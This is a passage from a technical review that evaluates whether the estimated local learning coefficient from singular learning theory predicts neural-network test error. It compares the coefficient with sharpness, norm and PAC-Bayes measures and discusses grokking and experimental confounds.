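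Skalse doesn't find the first puzzle very mysterious. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model, so it hardly matters whether a model has more parameters than it needs. Skalse also objects that results about unlimited data are uninteresting, because classical theory already guarantees good generalization in that limit. But the λ/n law also gives a rate, and the difference between 0.017 and 15.5 for the digit classifier shows how much a low coefficient could matter at a realistic n.

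One commenter suggested connecting λ with simplicity by arguing that if a narrow network generates the data, a wider one has spare neurons and therefore a low coefficient, so networks learn such data more easily. The upper bound for ReLU networks supports this. Skalse replied that the argument assumes small networks resemble the processes behind real data, and that this match between prior and world is what needs explaining.

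Skalse's own explanation is that the map from weights to functions gives most of the volume to simple functions. Another commenter objected that this is true of any map with a short description. If a function occupies a large share of the weight space, a few bits can pick out its region, so the function has a short description too. So a complex function can never have a large share, even in a polynomial model that generalizes badly. Neural networks must differ in which simple functions receive a large volume, and neither account explains that.

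### Programs and their coefficients

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study the LLC of programs. They represent Turing machines as points in a continuous space of "noisy" programs, where a universal machine sometimes misreads an instruction. The loss measures how poorly the noisy program predicts the outputs of a target function, so a correct program is a minimum.

To second order, the shape of the loss depends on which single misreadings change the output. Let g_i(x) be the number of ways that one misreading of entry i makes the output wrong on input x. Murfet and Troiani show that, for a polynomial with the same geometry as the loss, the second derivative in directions i and j is twice the average of g_i(x)g_j(x). The minimum is regular only if every entry of the code influences the output independently. They argue that typical programs are far from meeting this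 condition.

Error correction lowers the coefficient. If no single misreading can change the output, every g_i is zero, and so is the Hessian. The loss then rises at fourth order or more slowly, and by the earlier volume argument λ is at most d/4. More generally, if it takes at least k misreadings to cause an error, λ is at most d/(2k).

The LLC, λ, depends on more than program length. Short programs tend to have a lower λ because instructions that the machine never uses add nothing to it, but redundant instructions that protect against errors can also lower it. Two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients, so the posterior can give one algorithm more weight than the other.

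The bound in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, discussed in the previous section, connects λ with program length more loosely. If a model has a short description, fits the data well and has a low λ, then the data have a short description too. The lookup-table example is consistent with this, because describing that model requires writing out the whole table. But the bound does not imply that simple data give a neural network a low λ, and an explanation of why neural networks tend to learn simple functions would have to show that.

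## How well the coefficient predicts test error beside other measures

The λ/n law concerns a Bayesian average and the exact coefficient, so it doesn't show whether the estimate λ̂ predicts a trained network's test error. Researchers test such a measure by training many networks, computing it for each one, and checking whether it ranks them in the same order as their test error. Large studies have tested norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures this way, but the evidence for λ̂ comes from a few smaller experiments, most of which vary one training setting at a time.

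### How the tests work

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared about 40 measures. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network used a different combination of seven settings, with three possible values per setting: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted which networks generalize better.

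They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation τ. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalization gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average over all pairs, so a τ of 0.5 means the measure orders three quarters of the pairs correctly.

A measure can score well on τ just by reflecting one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflects depth perfectly and is otherwise random would get 0.36. So they also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, averaged the results for each setting, and averaged those over the seven settings. On this score, Ψ, the depth measure gets only 0.11.

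Neither score shows that a measure influences test error. A higher learning rate might lower both the measure and the test error, even if the measure has no influence on the error. As a partial check, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure still provides about the ranking once one or two of the settings are known.

### Norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures

The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average τ when only the learning rate varies and when only the depth varies.

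| Measure | τ | Ψ | Learning rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.91 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.91 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
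| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The last row is a benchmark made by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, to the true generalization gap. Sharpness relative to weight size slightly beat this benchmark on Ψ. The spectral bound, which multiplies together the largest singular values of the layers, ranked networks largely in the wrong order. The parameter count did badly because deeper networks generalized better in this experiment.

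The learning rate alone predicts test error well. When only the learning rate varied, the rule "a higher rate generalizes better" scored 0.73, nearly as high as the best sharpness measure. A measure computed from the trained weights has to predict better than that rule to add anything.

Averages can also hide consistent failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) looked at the worst case instead. They compared pairs of combinations of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten training runs of each combination. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in test error. They left out comparisons in which the difference in error was too small to distinguish from noise. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths remained, because changing the width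 hardly affected the error.

Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong every time in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some bounds based on norms grew with the size of the training set in small networks. Norms did best when the learning rate varied. All the measures had difficulty predicting the effect of depth. One PAC-Bayes measure did well in comparisons between three and four layers but failed completely between four and five, mostly on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted.

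### Sharpness in larger models

The good results for sharpness did not carry over to larger models. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness, which doesn't change when layers are rescaled. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on test sets where the error ranged from 45% to 95%. Among the image model CLIP and 71 fine-tuned versions, the less sharp models did worse on unusual kinds of images.

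They also trained 200 ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the networks the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness mainly tracked the learning rate, which helps it predict test error when a high learning rate improves generalization. This is often the case in training from scratch, but not in fine-tuning, where a high rate can destroy useful features.

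A diagonal linear network shows why no single measure may work everywhere. This model multiplies each input by a product of two weights, u_i v_i. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of these products and the worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Average-case sharpness is a good guide when the true solution has few nonzero coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is a good guide when it has many. The theoretical LLC, λ, does not help in this model. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the population loss is proportional to Σ(u_i v_i − b_i)², where b_i are the true coefficients, and each term adds 1/2 to λ whether or not b_i is zero. With 200 inputs, λ is therefore 100 for any true solution.

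The path norm, which did fairly well in 2019, is unstable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures of clothing with training sets of 100 to 50,000 examples. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell as the training set grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 10⁵. The test error was similar in all three cases. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes but gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though these datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

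The measure that did best in their tests is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data, so it is conceptually similar to the free energy of the whole model. It tracked dataset difficulty, the amount of label noise and training set size. But it doesn't use the trained weights, and by construction it gives the same value to every network with the same architecture and training data, so it can't be used to choose between two training runs.

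### λ̂ in image classifiers

None of these comparisons includes a score for λ̂. The first three predate it, and Zhang and Louis leave it out of their main experiments. Lau and colleagues did not compare λ̂ with norms or PAC-Bayes measures under the protocol above. Their main evidence comes from ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each value of a setting.

| Setting varied | Range | Other settings | Training steps |
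|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01 | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty | 0 to 0.1 | learning rate 0.001, batch size 512 | 50,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were associated with a lower estimated coefficient λ̂ and higher test accuracy. In most runs the training loss fell to about zero, so these networks could not have been told apart by their training loss. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave similar results. A stronger L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, was also associated with lower λ̂.

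These three experiments provide less evidence than three independent ones would. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size and momentum all change the amount of noise in stochastic gradient descent and so reflect essentially the same trend. A common measure of this noise is the learning rate divided by the batch size and by one minus the momentum. By that measure, the noise varied 40-fold in the first experiment, 64-fold in the second and tenfold in the third. Jiang and colleagues warn against this design, in which one setting may drive both the measure being tested and the test error. The ResNet18 results show that λ̂ responds to training noise in the expected direction, but they don't show that it predicts test error better than the learning rate does.

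In the digit-classifier experiment, λ̂ was lower on average for entropy-SGD than for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Lau and colleagues compare only the estimates, not test accuracies, so the experiment can't show whether λ̂ predicts test error. It is better seen as a check that λ̂ reflects the local free energy, which entropy-SGD is designed to minimize.

### What else could lower λ̂

Under the λ/n law, even a difference of 1,000 in λ would account for a difference of only 0.02 in test loss on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. If the test losses of two networks differ by much more than that, the correlation with λ̂ must have some other source.

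In the first three experiments, λ̂ may partly reflect curvature, because the sampler's chains were too short to settle in flat directions. The step size was 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the chains had at most 3,000 steps. In that time, the noise alone would move each weight by about 0.024, while the pull toward w* would allow a standard deviation of 1 in a settled chain. On a quadratic loss at the standard temperature, a direction with curvature 1 would add 0.47 to λ̂ after 3,000 steps, close to the full 0.5. A direction with curvature 0.01 would add only 0.014, although it would add 0.49 once the chain had settled. Such flat directions contribute almost in proportion to their curvature, so λ̂ partly behaves like the trace of the Hessian.

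Training at a high learning rate rules out strongly curved minima. For plain gradient descent, the limit on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 at a rate of 0.2. So λ̂ may have fallen as the learning rate rose for the same reason that sharpness does, and may predict test error just as poorly where a high learning rate makes that error worse. The fine-tuned CLIP models would be a good test of this.

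The size of the weights could have a similar effect. ResNet18 normalizes the output of each convolution, so doubling a convolution's weights leaves the function unchanged but divides their curvatures by four. The gradient is perpendicular to those weights, so every step of plain gradient descent increases their norm, especially at high learning rates. A larger norm lowers the curvatures and, with the same sampler settings, λ̂, while the theoretical coefficient stays the same.

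The L2 experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because the penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise λ̂, yet λ̂ fell. But that experiment is also biased, because Lau and colleagues trained on the penalized loss and sampled from the loss without the penalty. The trained weights are not a minimum of the unpenalized loss, which usually still slopes downward toward larger weights, and this slope lowers λ̂.

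Zhang and Louis describe a way to vary the size of a network's weights without changing the function it computes. They prove that a normalized network trained with a fixed learning rate and weight decay computes the same function at every step as one trained with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable weight decay schedule. The weights can reach a much larger norm in the second run. Since the two networks compute the same function, any difference in λ̂ between them would come from the estimator.

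The batch size experiment also didn't control for the number of passes through the data. Every run had the same number of steps, so runs with a batch size of 16 made 32 passes, while those with a batch size of 1,024 made 2,048. The large-batch runs therefore had both less noise and far more exposure to the training data. Stopping every run at the same training loss would make the comparison fairer, but not perfect. Jiang and colleagues stopped all their networks near a training loss of 0.01, and the small remaining differences in loss still correlated with the generalization gap, with a Ψ of 0.15.

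### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training data without generalizing, and its test accuracy jumps much later. Grokking is a useful case for λ̂ because the training loss is already near zero when test accuracy jumps. The usual task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. It derives exact coefficients for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions per neuron affect the function. For a typical solution that uses K neurons, as long as K is not too large,

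λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 53 and K = 128, λ is 10,112, just below 10,176, which is half the parameter count. A typical solution is therefore almost regular, and a much lower coefficient requires a special solution that uses fewer neurons. The paper applies the same formula to such solutions, with K as the number of neurons in use. This gives a lower bound, because idle neurons can still contribute to λ. An idle neuron with no incoming weights can contribute as much as p/2, or 26.5 here, compared with 79 for an active one.

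In the paper's experiments, λ̂ tracked the onset of generalization, although it was computed from the training data alone. It also varied with how severe the grokking was under different training settings. The onset result is more interesting than the ResNet18 result because the change happens within a single run, so a difference in learning rate can't explain it. But weight decay may shrink the weights over the same period, which can also change λ̂.

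A memorizing network has a high test loss because its function is wrong, so the λ/n law doesn't explain this correlation. The argument for the generalizing solution is that the posterior favors it, which doesn't by itself make it the correct solution.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy predicts when grokking happens. Borrowing from the theory of chemical reaction rates, Lakkapragada hypothesized that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of all pairs in addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. For these, the slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The analysis also leaves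 out the 332 networks that never grokked, so it can't show whether λ̂ distinguishes networks that will generalize from those that won't.

### When the relationship reverses

During most of training, λ̂ and test error move in opposite directions. Lau and colleagues cite work on the toy model of superposition in which the loss goes down in steps while the LLC goes up in steps, and λ̂ also rises during the training of the Pythia models. Across checkpoints pooled from such runs, a higher λ̂ would go with a lower test error. The ResNet18 pattern is the reverse because the comparison is between different runs, most of which have already fitted the training data. A low λ̂ can mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it has not learned much yet, so only networks with a similar training loss are worth comparing.

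Label noise can make a measure seem to predict test error better than it does. A network that fits randomly changed labels has to memorize them, which should raise λ̂, and it will also have a higher test error. A study that mixed clean and noisy datasets might therefore find a strong correlation between λ̂ and test error even if the two were unrelated among networks trained on the same data. Jiang and colleagues consider such comparisons artificial, and Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude them because changing the labels changes the loss surface. Zhang and Louis treat label noise as a separate test. The path norm failed it because its trend with increasing noise reversed when Adam's learning rate changed tenfold.

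Lakkapragada mentions one reversal in a footnote, without presenting the data. On a regression task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized the examples had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, which generalized. This is consistent with the theory, because the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model. But Jiang and colleagues expect a good measure to help in choosing between architectures, and this result means that λ̂ is unreliable for that purpose.

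λ̂ can also respond to properties of the data that don't affect the theoretical coefficient. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 500 points and got estimates below half the number of coefficients, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower interval. The paper suggests that different polynomials become equivalent on a short interval, which would make the model singular. But two polynomials that agree on any interval are identical, so the model is still regular. A likelier cause is weak curvature. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is below 10⁻⁷, so the coefficient of x¹⁰ hardly affects the loss and the sampler treats it as free. At degrees of 500 and above there are also more coefficients than data points, which makes the training loss exactly flat in some directions.

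Another of these experiments does not show whether λ̂ tracks the difficulty of the task or the number of parameters. Lakkapragada trained autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, on data that varied in r dimensions. λ̂ rose almost exactly linearly with r. But the network's narrowest layer also had r units, and each extra unit adds 257 parameters, so the parameter count rose linearly too.

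### Cost, data and guarantees

| Measure | What it requires | Computation | Guarantee on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms | weights only | a few sums or products | some bounds, usually too loose to be useful |
| Worst-case sharpness | training data | about 20 gradient steps per batch | some bounds, usually too loose |
| PAC-Bayes bound | training data and a prior | many evaluations with noisy weights | yes, and fairly tight in some cases |
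| λ̂ | training data and weights near a minimum | thousands of gradient steps | none |
| Held-out error | new labeled data | one pass through the new data | yes, and tight |

In the learning rate experiment, each estimate of λ̂ took 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images, or about 123 passes through the training set. Training the network took about 307 passes. With an estimate every 1,000 training steps, measuring λ̂ processed about 12 times as much data as training did.

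Held-out data are hard to beat for predicting test error. If a network gets 10% of 10,000 new images wrong, that result gives its true error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Dziugaite and colleagues note that such a test measures the error precisely but doesn't explain it. A measure computed from the weights is useful if it helps explain why one network generalizes better than another, or if labeled test data are scarce.

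A proper comparison is computationally feasible. The ResNet18 experiments took 287 GPU hours in total for 208 training runs and several thousand estimates. Adding λ̂ to a grid like the one Jiang and colleagues used would take about 2,200 estimates, one for each trained network. Such a study could measure how much λ̂ improves predictions of test error once the learning rate, the training loss and the trace of the Hessian are known.
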